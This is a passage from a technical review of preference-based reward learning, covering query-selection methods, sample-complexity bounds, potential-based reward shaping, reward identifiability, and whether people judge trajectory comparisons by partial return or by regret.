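The studies of volume removal, information gain and DemPref assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. Neural reward models have too many parameters for exact calculations, so researchers approximate the set of candidate reward functions with a small ensemble of networks, as Christiano and colleagues did. The agent's behaviour also limits which pairs of trajectories are available.

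*UBP2*, by Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), changes both how the agent behaves and which pairs are chosen for comparison. The agent learns to predict how its environment responds to its actions, then plans by simulating sequences of actions. It favours sequences with a high predicted reward, and adds a bonus where its ensembles' estimates of the reward, the environment or the long-run value are uncertain. From the resulting trajectories, the program selects pairs whose predicted reward is both high and uncertain.

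On ten Meta-World tasks with a scripted labeller, UBP2's success rate averaged 76.1% over training. Without the bonuses or the selection rule, the same system averaged 62.6%, and two methods that do not plan averaged 61.6% and 60.8%. With the bonuses but without the selection rule, UBP2 averaged 69.3%, so the choice of pairs accounts for about half of the gain. Nabail and colleagues also tried a common alternative, which picks the pairs whose predicted answer is closest to 50:50. Its success rate at opening a door was 0.1%. Like volume removal, this alternative can favour pairs that are hard to tell apart, although the experiment does not show that this caused the failure.

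People often can't rank two almost identical clips, although a scripted labeller can. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) measured this with five people and 105 pairs of videos of a four-legged robot. The participants had to say which robot was closer to a reference video in body height and tilt. On the most similar pairs, they answered "can't decide" about 60% of the time. When the difference was large enough, they could always decide and were always correct.

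DAPPER trains a second network on labellers' "can't decide" answers to predict whether a labeller can tell two behaviours apart. The agent earns a reward for behaviour that the labeller prefers and for behaviour that is easy to distinguish from that of its earlier policies. After each update of the reward model, DAPPER trains a new policy from scratch, because a policy that continues from the last one tends to produce similar clips. Each question compares the new policy with an old one.

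Kadokawa and colleagues mainly tested their method, DAPPER, with a scripted labeller that gave no answer when two clips differed by less than a set amount. DAPPER needed about a tenth as many questions as earlier methods, though still hundreds. When the labeller could judge only large differences, a standard method that compares clips from a single policy failed to learn the target posture within 2,000 questions. DAPPER retrains from scratch, which takes a lot of computation, but it still finished in about half the time of the fastest version of the standard method. Always picking the most distinguishable pairs made learning less efficient because the questions became too similar.

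They also replaced the scripted labeller with GPT-5, an OpenAI model that accepts images. It received three frames from each video and could answer "can't decide". The table compares GPT-5's labels for the pairs each method produced, with accuracy measured against the target posture.

| | Standard method | DAPPER |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs without a clear answer | 46.9% | 23.6% |
| Label accuracy | 61.9% | 84.7% |

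GPT-5's labels were 22.8 percentage points more accurate with DAPPER than with the standard method, a relative gain of 37%. The paper gives the gain as approximately 20%. GPT-5 was the labeller in both cases, so the improvement came from the pairs it had to judge. The robot learned the target posture with DAPPER and almost nothing with the standard method. The test covers only one task with two visible features, and accuracy varied by more than 12 points between runs, but it is still good evidence that an AI labeller's accuracy depends heavily on which pairs it sees.

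### Reusing answers from other tasks

Another way to save labels is to reuse those from earlier tasks. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 human labels on each of a few source tasks and none on the new task. It turns each clip into a list of numbers and represents a pair by the difference between its two lists. It then matches each pair from the new task to labelled pairs from the source tasks and labels it by a weighted vote, in which closer matches count for more. A label gets less weight in training the reward model if the vote is split or the new pair looks unlike anything in the source tasks.

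For example, a pair of clips from a task of sweeping an object into a hole matched a pair from a task of closing a window, because in both pairs the better clip approached the object more efficiently. In simulation, the method did as well as, and sometimes better than, training on labels computed from the new task's true reward. Part of its advantage is that the reward model has already been trained on the source tasks. On a real robot arm, the method stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10. PEARL, an earlier method that matches the raw movements, succeeded in 2 of 10 and 1 of 10.

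There were only ten attempts per task, but the gaps are large. The method relies on people wanting similar things in both tasks, such as direct and smooth movements. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work when the new task depends on a quality that no source task involved.

### What theory says about the number of comparisons

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, analyse an agent that has a fixed set of labelled pairs and can't ask for more. A single policy produced all the trajectories, each H steps long with a reward between 0 and 1 per step. The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.

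The data must cover what the best policy does. For each step, state and action, the coverage condition divides how often the best policy is in that state and takes that action by how often the data policy does. The coverage coefficient C is the largest of these ratios. In the corridor, suppose the best policy is always in cell 2 at the third step and moves right, but only one in ten recorded runs does the same. The ratio is 10. If no run could contain this move, the ratio would be infinite and the theorem would give no guarantee.

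With n labelled pairs, the learned policy's expected return falls short of the best policy's by at most about

H²√(C/n),

leaving out logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the comparison model. Halving the shortfall therefore takes four times as many pairs, and so does a coefficient of 4 instead of 1. For trajectories twice as long, the same guarantee takes 16 times as many pairs, or four times as many if the shortfall may grow in proportion to the length. The omitted constants could be large in long tasks, where many pairs have such unequal returns that the answer is almost certain and carries little information.

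This is an upper bound, and good data or well-chosen questions may need far fewer labels. Ren and Xie prove that the dependence on length is unavoidable when each trajectory comes with a numerical score, but they don't prove this for comparisons. The upper bound also assumes that the return is a sum of step rewards. If a trajectory instead counts as a success only when every step succeeds, the number of scored trajectories needed can double with each extra step. By their bound, guaranteeing an expected success rate within 12.5 percentage points of the best at 20 steps requires at least 262,144 trajectories.

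Even unlimited comparisons determine only the differences between returns, because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on those differences. This is harmless here because adding the same amount to every trajectory's return raises every policy's expected return equally, so the best policy stays the same.

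## Which changes to a reward leave behaviour unchanged, and can comparisons detect them?

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves behaviour unchanged, just as adding the same amount to every trajectory's return does. If each move in the corridor earns −2 instead of −1, every return doubles and the direct run still has the highest. Potential-based shaping is a less obvious case because it adds a different amount at each step, γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state). Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any potential Φ in any environment.

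### Why the shaping terms cancel

Take a trajectory of three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. With the usual discounting, the shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of each intermediate state appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, and the two cancel. For a trajectory of T steps, this gives

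shaped return = original return + γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state).

The agent does not choose its first state, so the term −Φ(first state) is the same for every policy. The other term is zero if terminal states have a potential of zero. In a task that never ends, it goes to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, which preserves the whole ranking of policies.

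In the corridor, shaping with Φ(s) = s − 4 adds 4 to the return of a run from cell 0. The direct run's return rises from −4 to 0, and the dithering run's rises from −6 to −2. Adding the shaped rewards step by step gives the same totals, since each move right earns 0 and the dithering run's one move left earns −2.

A second proof also covers environments with chance in them. Let Q∗(s, a) be the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

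Q∗(s, a) = average of [r + γ max Q∗(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, subtracts Φ(s) from both sides and rearranges:

Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q∗(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, so the shaped value of an action is Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every action in a state, so the best action and the optimal advantages do not change.

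*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops an analogy with physics, where the energy needed to climb a hill depends on the start and end of the climb but not on the path. A walker who returns to the starting point has gained no height. Bonuses for progress that lack this property can fail badly. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

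Other additions can preserve the optimal behaviour in one environment but change it in another. If a designer adds a penalty of 4 to every move left in the corridor, moving right is still optimal. No potential produces this change, because keeping the rewards for moves right the same would require equal potentials in all cells, and then the rewards for moves left would stay the same too. Now suppose the agent is on a circular track, with the goal one move to the left or three moves to the right. The penalty lowers the total reward for the short route from −1 to −5, while the long route still gives −3, so the agent takes the long route.

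Ng and colleagues proved that any added reward that is not potential-based can make a wrong policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Jenner and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping remains the only safe addition even if the designer knows that some moves are impossible, such as jumping across a grid. Their proof requires that whenever two different states can follow the current one, different actions can lead to them.

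### Conditions for the guarantee

Devlin and Kudenko (2012) point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the shaping term must use the same discount as the agent. Suppose γ is 0.9 in the corridor, and Φ is 30 at cell 3 and 0 elsewhere. Moving from cell 2 to cell 3 earns a bonus of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Moving back loses 30, which is discounted to 27 because it comes a step later, so the round trip gains nothing. If the designer leaves γ out of the shaping term, arriving earns 30 and leaving still counts as −27. Each round trip then gains 3, more than the 1.9 lost on the two moves. From cell 2, moving back and forth forever is worth 5.8, whereas going to the goal is worth 1.1.

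Shaping can make an agent choose the wrong behaviour unless terminal states have a potential of zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. Entering the first earns a reward of 100 and entering the second earns nothing, but their potentials are 10 and 1,000. Without discounting, shaping makes the first worth 110 and the second worth 1,000, so the agent chooses the second. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping term on the last step, but this doesn't solve the problem because the states just before the end can have equally misleading potentials.

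A task with a single goal needs the same care when γ is below 1, because the term γ^T Φ(goal) depends on how long the agent takes to reach the goal. A negative potential at the goal therefore rewards delay.

Time limits also create terminal states. Suppose each corridor run stops after three steps, and one run ends in cell 3 and another in cell 1. Both have a return of −3, but if the final state keeps its potential Φ(s) = s − 4, the first run's shaped return is 2 higher. Grześ's rule is to use a potential of zero for whichever state a run stops in, even if the same state keeps its usual potential in runs that continue. Alternatively, the algorithm can treat the time limit as an interruption and add its estimate of what the agent would have earned afterwards. Shaping lowers that value by the state's potential, so the final potential cancels and does not have to be set to zero.

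Ng and colleagues assumed a fixed potential, but a designer may want to improve it during training. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the guarantee still holds if the program uses each state's potential as it was when the agent arrived there. Suppose there is no discounting, and Φ is 3 when the agent reaches cell 3, but an update raises it to 5 before the agent leaves. The program added 3 to the reward on arrival, so it must subtract 3 on departure. If it subtracts the new value, 2 points fail to cancel. As long as the program uses the value from arrival, the potential never has to converge, which Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated with potentials that kept changing at random. Their result matters for potentials learned from comparisons, which change as new labels come in.

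### The same optimum, but a different search

The theorem covers which policies are optimal, but not how fast an agent finds one. Many learning algorithms estimate the value of each action in each state, called its Q-value, and update the estimate with experience. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that shaping with a fixed potential leads to the same updates as raising the initial Q-values in each state by Φ(s). A potential is therefore a first guess about how good each state is. Experience eventually corrects a bad guess, but this takes time.

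A natural target for the potential is the optimal value, V∗, because the shaped rewards then equal the optimal advantages on average, as they did in the corridor. Ng and colleagues approximated V∗ in a grid where each step had a reward of −1 and each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Their approximation was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Such potentials reduced the learning time.

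However, even a perfect potential can fail to help. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used Φ = V∗ in a grid of 25 by 25 cells. When all Q-values started at 0, the agent soon found good routes, although its performance took much longer to stabilise. When they all started at −1, or all at 1, it did not learn the task within 100,000 steps. If the Q-values start too low, a bad action looks better than the untried ones, so the agent keeps repeating it. If they start too high, each action turns out worse than its estimate, so the agent has to try them all, often several times.

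Adding a constant to the potential can correct such a mismatch. Adding c to the potential of every non-terminal state changes each ordinary step's reward by (γ − 1)c and the final step's reward by −c. With γ = 0.95 and c = −20, an ordinary step gains 1 and the final step gains 20. The discounted total of these changes is 20 for a run of any length, so the optimal policies stay the same. A step whose reward was −1 now has a reward of 0, before the rest of the shaping is added, which suits an agent whose Q-values start at 0.

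In a grid with these numbers, this was the only shift tested that helped the agent learn within 250,000 steps, and some of the five runs still failed. The program stopped episodes after 250 steps and also gave the large final bonus on the last step before that limit, so some agents kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out. With a neural network in place of a table of Q-values, the effect was weaker but in the expected direction. On Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley and the reward is −1 per step, the agent did best with the shift that adds 1 to ordinary steps. On Cart Pole, where the agent gets 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright, shifts that raised the reward further made learning fail.

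### What unlimited comparisons determine

Two rewards are indistinguishable if a labeller using either one would give each answer with the same probability. This matters only when the two rewards lead to different optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which rewards remain indistinguishable under different kinds of data. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, a known discount, unlimited labels for every pair of trajectories, and a labeller who judges by the discounted sum of rewards. In the noisy case, the labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with a known level of noise. In the noise-free case, the labeller always picks the trajectory with the higher sum.

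| Unlimited labels | Changes to the reward that the labels cannot detect | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | Changes to the rewards of impossible moves | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all start states; changes to the rewards of moves the agent can never reach | Yes |
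| Noise-free comparisons of segments of any length | Multiplying by a positive number; changes to the rewards of impossible moves; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of single-step rewards and which of them are zero | Not always |
| Noise-free comparisons of full trajectories | At least multiplying by a positive number, shaping with equal potential at all start states, and changes to the rewards of moves the agent can never reach | Not always |
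| Noise-free choices between gambles over full trajectories | Exactly the three changes in the row above | Yes |

The proof for noisy comparisons of segments is short. It compares a single step with an empty segment, in which the agent is in a state and takes no action. The empty segment has a return of 0, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the step's reward directly:

r = ln(P / (1 − P)),

where P is the probability that the labeller prefers the step. If a labeller prefers a move in the corridor to no move 27% of the time, the move's reward is ln(0.27 / 0.73), or about −1. The same calculation works for every possible move.

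Such labels can also detect shaping, although shaping doesn't change the optimal policies. With the plain reward, the segments 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 2 tie at −2. After shaping with Φ(s) = s − 4, their sums are 0 and −2, and the labeller would prefer the first segment 88% of the time. Shaping changes this comparison because the two segments don't share the same start and end cells.

Comparisons of full trajectories cannot detect the shaping if all the trajectories start in the same state. The direct run from cell 0 beats the dithering run by 2 with either reward, so the labeller prefers it 88% of the time in both cases. If the trajectories start in two different states, comparisons can detect any difference between those states' potentials. For example, the direct run from cell 2 has a plain return of −2 and the direct run from cell 0 has a plain return of −4, so a labeller would prefer the shorter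 run 88% of the time. After shaping with Φ(s) = s − 4, both runs have a return of 0, so the labeller would prefer each half the time.

Skalse and colleagues also prove the converse, that if comparisons of full trajectories can't distinguish two rewards, the rewards must differ by shaping, except on moves the agent can never reach. Since the labels match, the two rewards give every full trajectory returns that differ by the same constant. All continuations from a reachable state can follow the same opening moves, so the difference between the two returns from that state onward must be the same for every continuation. This difference depends only on the state, and it is the potential.

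### Why a labeller's mistakes are informative

A labeller who makes mistakes can provide more information than one who never does. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that explains why. An agent can play safe for a reward of 0, or gamble, with an even chance of winning a prize of 11 or losing 10. Gambling is worth 0.5 on average, so it is optimal. If the prize is 9 instead, gambling is worth −0.5 on average, so playing safe is optimal.

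A labeller who never makes mistakes gives the same labels whichever prize is on offer, ranking winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing. An algorithm cannot learn from any number of these labels whether the agent should gamble, because they record the order of the outcomes but not how much better one is than another.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes become rarer as the distance between two outcomes' rewards grows, so the distance can be estimated from how often they occur. The labeller wrongly prefers the safe outcome to the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is 9. An algorithm with unlimited labels can tell these rates apart, but in practice nobody will collect enough. The prizes are easier to distinguish when the differences in reward are small relative to the labeller's noise. If all the rewards are a tenth as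 large, the labeller prefers the win 75% of the time with the larger prize and 71% with the smaller one, and a few thousand labels would be enough to tell these rates apart.

The argument also depends on the exact form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress. If a labeller presses the wrong key in 10% of comparisons, however large the difference in reward, the rates contain no information about the size of that difference. An algorithm can also be misled by a smaller error in its assumptions about the noise. Suppose labellers follow Thurstone's model, in which the noise is normally distributed, and the prize is exactly twice the loss. They might prefer playing safe over losing in 84% of comparisons, and winning over playing safe in 98%. An algorithm that assumes logistic noise would conclude that the prize is about 2.25 times the loss. At a 32% chance of winning, it would recommend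 the gamble, although the gamble loses on average.

Asking labellers directly about gambles avoids this dependence on mistakes. A labeller who compares the gamble with the safe option, instead of one outcome with another, accepts the gamble when the prize is 11 and declines it when the prize is 9. Varying the odds would measure the distances precisely, since the labeller should be indifferent when the chance of winning is 47.6% for a prize of 11, or 52.6% for a prize of 9. This is the standard method of utility theory, and it explains the last row of the table. But a video clip shows only one outcome, so the usual comparisons of clips don't include gambles.

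Noise-free labels can also fail to identify the best behaviour in a deterministic environment. Knox and colleagues construct such cases for segments of fixed length. For example, an agent might fall into a pit in one step, with a reward of −3, or walk to the exit in two steps, with a reward of −1 each. Walking is better because its return is −2. If each walking step had a reward of −2 instead, walking would have a return of −4 and falling would be better. A labeller who compares single steps prefers a walking step to the fall in both cases, so the labels cannot distinguish the two rewards.

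### Adding a constant to every step

Noisy labels leave some problems unsolved. Adding 2 to the reward for every move in the corridor changes that reward from −1 to 1, so the direct run now has a return of 4 and the dithering run has a return of 6. An agent that never reaches cell 4 can collect reward forever, so the optimal policy is to avoid the goal.

Comparisons of segments with the same number of moves cannot detect this change, with or without noise, because both sums rise by the same amount. For example, the segments 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 2 each summed to −2 and now each sum to 2. Knox and colleagues use this to prove that the partial-return model fails to identify the reward in tasks where trajectories can have different lengths. Labels based on regret would not have this problem, because the constant changes which moves are optimal.

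Because of this failure, Knox and colleagues found that rewards fitted with the partial-return model performed disastrously in grid worlds with a goal unless they added a workaround. This happened with both human and synthetic labels. The usual practice of shifting the fitted rewards to a mean of zero is also unsafe in such tasks. In the corridor, where every move has a reward of −1, it would make every reward 0 and remove any reason to reach the goal. Christiano and colleagues normalised their rewards this way, but they had also stopped episodes from ending early.

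A common way to avoid the problem is to give every trajectory the same length. Suppose every corridor run lasts ten steps, and an agent that reaches cell 4 waits there at a reward of 0 per step. The direct run has a return of −4, and a run that never arrives has −10. Adding 2 to every step, including the waiting, changes the returns to 16 and 10, so the direct run's return is still 6 higher. However, the labelled segments must include some waiting, or the reward model has no evidence that waiting at the goal is better than moving.

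Theorem 3.8 of Skalse and colleagues, in the first row of the table, implies that noisy comparisons of segments determine the reward of every possible move, including any constant. This is consistent with the failure above because the theorem allows segments of unequal length. For example, the one-step segment 2, 3 has a sum of −1 and the two-step segment 2, 1, 2 has a sum of −2, so a labeller prefers the shorter one 73% of the time. After the change, the sums are 1 and 2, and the labeller prefers the shorter one 27% of the time.

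People probably could not give such answers reliably. The theorem's proof requires the labeller to say whether one step is better than no step at all, and it's hard to know how a person would judge an empty clip. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on allowing segments of any length, and they leave open what happens when segments have a minimum or maximum length. Complete runs of different lengths are more natural to compare, though they take much longer to watch than short clips. A person who sees one run reach the goal in four moves and another in six can say that the first is better, and this answer is evidence against the reward of 1 per move.

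Müller and Kudenko point out that adding a constant to the reward at every step is the same as shaping with a constant potential. For example, at γ = 0.9, a potential of −20 everywhere adds 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2 to each step. In a task that never ends, this is harmless by the shaping theorem. In a task with a goal, the goal's potential must be zero, so proper shaping would add 20 to the final step. Adding only 2 there leaves out 18, which gives the agent a reason not to finish.

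Comparisons of single-step segments don't determine the discount either. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait one step, with no reward or penalty for waiting, and get a reward of 2. Waiting is better at γ = 0.9, where it is worth 1.8, but not at γ = 0.4, where it is worth only 0.8. A labeller who compares single steps prefers the reward of 2 to the reward of 1 equally often in both cases. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known systems for training language models on comparisons use one-step segments, so their data can't determine a discount. Skalse and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that the algorithm is given the discount.

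### Using the reward in a different environment

A designer may fit a reward in a simulator and then use it on a real robot, where the same action can have different results. Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues concerns this kind of transfer for data that depend on an action's possible outcomes only through their average reward. Expert demonstrations are an example, because an expert who chooses well responds to what an action is worth on average.

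In the example with a prize of 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average at even odds. A reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing gives the same average, so an expert would make the same choices under either reward. If the chance of winning drops to 20% in the new environment, the true value of the gamble is 0.2 × 11 − 0.8 × 10 = −5.8, but its value under the other reward is 0.2, so an agent trained on that reward would keep gambling.

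The theorem shows that the error can be arbitrarily large. A reward of about −165.3 for winning and 166.3 for losing also averages 0.5 at even odds, but it makes the gamble worth 100 when the chance of winning is 20%. The old data fix only an action's average reward under the old outcome probabilities. If the new environment changes those probabilities, then for any value, some reward fits the old data perfectly and gives the action that value.

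Data from a second environment can remove the ambiguity. If the gamble is known to be worth 0.5 at even odds and −5.8 at a 20% chance of winning, only the true rewards of 11 for winning and −10 for losing fit both values. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data in several environments for this reason.

Theorem 4.2 does not cover noisy comparisons by partial return. A labeller sees whether the gamble was won or lost, so the two outcomes get separate labels and an algorithm can work out both rewards. Labels based on regret are more prone to the problem because they depend on the quality of the decision rather than its outcome.

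The theorem assumes that the reward can depend on the state an action leads to. A reward model that takes only the current state and action as input avoids this ambiguity, but it has to assign the gamble the same reward at both odds, which can't be right for both.

Comparisons by partial return have a different weakness. If the new environment allows moves that were impossible in the old one, no earlier segment contains them, so even unlimited labels cannot determine their rewards. The reward model still assigns these moves a value, but it depends on how the network happens to generalise.

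## What do people judge when they compare two trajectories?

Most methods for learning from comparisons assume that people prefer the segment with the higher partial return. In 2022 Knox and colleagues argued that people instead judge the quality of the decisions in a segment, which they modelled as regret, the expected return lost through suboptimal actions. An algorithm can learn quite different things from the same comparisons, depending on which assumption it makes.

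### Partial return or regret

Both models apply the logistic function to a difference between two scores. The partial-return model is

P(first segment preferred) = logistic(partial return of first − partial return of second),

and the regret model is

P(first segment preferred) = logistic(regret of second − regret of first).

The order changes because a lower regret is better.

In the corridor, the segment 1, 2, 3 approaches the goal and the segment 3, 2, 1 moves away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that a labeller is equally likely to choose either. But the first segment contains only optimal moves, so its regret is 0. The second segment has a regret of 4, because each of its two moves has an optimal advantage of −2. The regret model therefore predicts that the labeller prefers the first segment with probability logistic(4) = 0.982.

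When actions have certain results and there is no discounting, regret depends on three quantities:

regret = V∗(first state) − [partial return + V∗(last state)].

For 3, 2, 1, this gives −1 − [−2 − 3] = 4. The three quantities are the partial return and how promising the agent's situation was before and after the segment.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference between partial return and regret with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. The first clip shows the car heading for the wall but stops before the crash. In the second, the car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. Suppose a scrape has a reward of −1 and a crash has a reward of −100. The first clip then has a partial return of 0 and the second has −1, so the partial-return model predicts that people are more likely to prefer the first. If the crash has become unavoidable by the end of the first clip, that clip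 has a regret of 100. The second has a regret of 0, because a scrape was the best result still possible.

The two models agree if both segments start in the same state and run to the end of a deterministic task. They can differ widely on short segments from tasks where the reward comes late. In chess, for example, every segment from the middle of a game has the same partial return, whether it contains a brilliant move or a blunder. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing whole trajectories, although this makes it harder to work out which steps deserve credit.

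### What the regret model assumes

Like the Bradley-Terry model, the regret model assumes logistic noise. It also assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is less plausible when they know little about the task.

Finally, the regret model assumes that people judge decisions and disregard luck. In the earlier example with a prize of 11, gambling is worth 0.5 on average and playing safe is worth 0. Gambling therefore has a regret of 0 even if the agent loses 10, while playing safe has a regret of 0.5. The regret model predicts that a labeller prefers a losing gamble to the safe choice 62% of the time, whereas the partial-return model predicts that the labeller almost always prefers the safe choice.

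Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and on how the question is presented. A third model, change in expected return, includes the effect of luck. It scores a segment by its partial return plus V∗(last state) minus V∗(first state), which is −10.5 for the losing gamble and −0.5 for playing safe. In a task without randomness, this score equals the negative of the regret, so this model and the regret model make the same predictions.

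Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret, unlimited labels for every pair of segments of a given length are enough to find the optimal policies. An optimal action has a regret of 0 and any other action has a positive regret. Segments made up only of optimal actions therefore have the lowest possible regret, and labellers prefer them to all others more than half the time. The labels identify these segments, and so the optimal actions in each state. Two reward functions that produce the same labels must therefore have the same optimal policies.

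The proof only requires that labellers choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time, and choose each segment equally often when the regrets are equal, so the noise doesn't have to be logistic. Labellers who never make mistakes also satisfy this, and their labels would distinguish a prize of 11 from a prize of 9, which noise-free labels based on partial return cannot do.

The theorem also holds when the discount is unknown or when rewards differ by a constant at every step, either of which can make the partial-return model fail. But it guarantees only that the optimal policies can be recovered in the environment where the labels were collected, not the reward itself.

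### Evidence from a delivery game

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move cost $1, or $2 on brick. Coins were worth $1 and roadblocks cost $1. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. Bad moves were easy to spot but the best route was hard to work out, so the game did not fully meet the assumption that people recognise optimal behaviour.

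The researchers discarded the answers of 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and 35 who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The other 50 people gave 1,812 usable answers. On answers held back from fitting, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.69 for a coin toss, 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.57 for the regret model. These losses correspond to typically giving a person's actual choice a probability of 50%, 54% and 56%, respectively.

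The regret model was therefore the better predictor, but neither model predicted individual answers well. The researchers deliberately included many pairs for which the two models predict different answers, so the losses may differ on ordinary pairs.

A more flexible model, which weights each of the three quantities in the regret formula separately, reduced the loss to 0.55. The table compares its weights with those that the two simpler models assume. Its weights are scaled so that partial return has a weight of 1.

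| | Value of first state | Partial return | Value of last state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-return model | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret model | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to people's answers | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People gave almost as much weight to where a segment ended as to the rewards within it. They adjusted for a good or bad start only about half as much as the regret model predicts.

Assmus and colleagues object that people may not know the optimal policy and so can't estimate regret. In their model, a labeller adds the rewards in a segment to the return that the agent being watched is likely to collect afterwards. This is easier for the labeller, but it ignores where the segment starts. For example, the corridor segments 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 3 have the same partial return and the same last cell, so this model predicts a tie. Their regrets are 0 and 2, so the regret model predicts that a labeller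 prefers the first segment 88% of the time. The weights from the delivery game lie about halfway between the two models. The game did not test whether people imagine the future of an optimal agent or of the agent they are watching.

### Which model leads to better policies?

Regret is harder to use for fitting a reward, because V∗ depends on the reward, which changes with every update, and solving the task again each time would be slow. Knox and colleagues instead calculated in advance how many coins, brick cells and other features each of 70 policies would encounter from each state. Multiplying these amounts by the current reward weights and adding the results gives each policy's return, and the highest return approximates V∗. This worked for a reward with six features, but it is harder for a robot whose reward is a neural network. Contrastive preference learning avoids the calculation by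 learning the policy directly, while still assuming that people judge by regret.

Knox and colleagues used both models to fit rewards to the human answers, then scored the resulting policies on the game's true reward, where 0 is no better than random moves and 1 is optimal. With about 180 answers or more, both models always produced policies that scored above 0.9. With about 20 to 90 answers, the regret model produced such policies more often than the other model.

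The partial-return model's score depended, however, on including pairs in which one van finished before the other. In the first 1,437 answers, the two vans in a pair always made the same number of moves before the segment or the game ended. On these answers, the partial-return model scored −12.7 and the regret model scored 0.999. Knox and colleagues then added pairs in which one van finished early, which raised the partial-return model's score to the level described above. When they removed only those pairs, its score fell back to −12.7. Much of its weakness therefore came from a known problem, which is that you can't tell from segments of equal length whether an extra move costs or earns money.

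The regret model also did better in simulations where each model learned from labels that followed its own assumption. With 30 labels, it led to near-optimal behaviour in 83 of 100 random grids, compared with 73 for the partial-return model. With 3,000 labels, the figures were 96 and 91.

The human evidence comes from one small game, and the participants had been taught its rewards. Tests with people are scarce in this field, and tests with scripted labellers cannot show how people judge. According to a review cited in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), fewer than half of the algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested with people other than their authors.

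Some researchers have nevertheless adopted the regret view. *RoDiF* (2026), a method for fine-tuning robot policies, assumes that people compare the optimal advantages of actions. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to language models that reason in steps. It argues that a person may prefer an unfinished piece of reasoning because it seems likely to lead to a good result, even if it has earned no reward so far.

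### When the fitted reward is really an advantage

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why methods based on partial return have worked so well, even if people judge by regret. The partial-return and regret models both add up one number per step for each trajectory, then apply the logistic function to the difference between the two sums. Training adjusts these numbers to best predict the labels. If the labels follow regret, the resulting numbers are the optimal advantages, although the method uses them as rewards.

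In the corridor, the program would learn a "reward" of 0 for each move right and −2 for each move left from cell 1, 2 or 3. In a task without randomness, these advantages equal the true reward shaped with the optimal value as the potential, so the optimal policies stay the same.

A more direct argument also covers tasks with randomness. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and no action has more, so no policy can have a return above 0. For any discount above 0, a policy achieves 0 only if it always chooses optimal actions. With a discount of 0, the agent picks the best action at each step, which is also optimal. An error in the discount therefore doesn't change which policies are optimal.

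The mistake can speed up learning, as a good potential does. In tests on 100 grids, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the fitted function than with the true reward. But an agent with accurate advantages doesn't need reinforcement learning, because it can choose the action with the highest advantage in each state. Knox and colleagues call this the greedy method.

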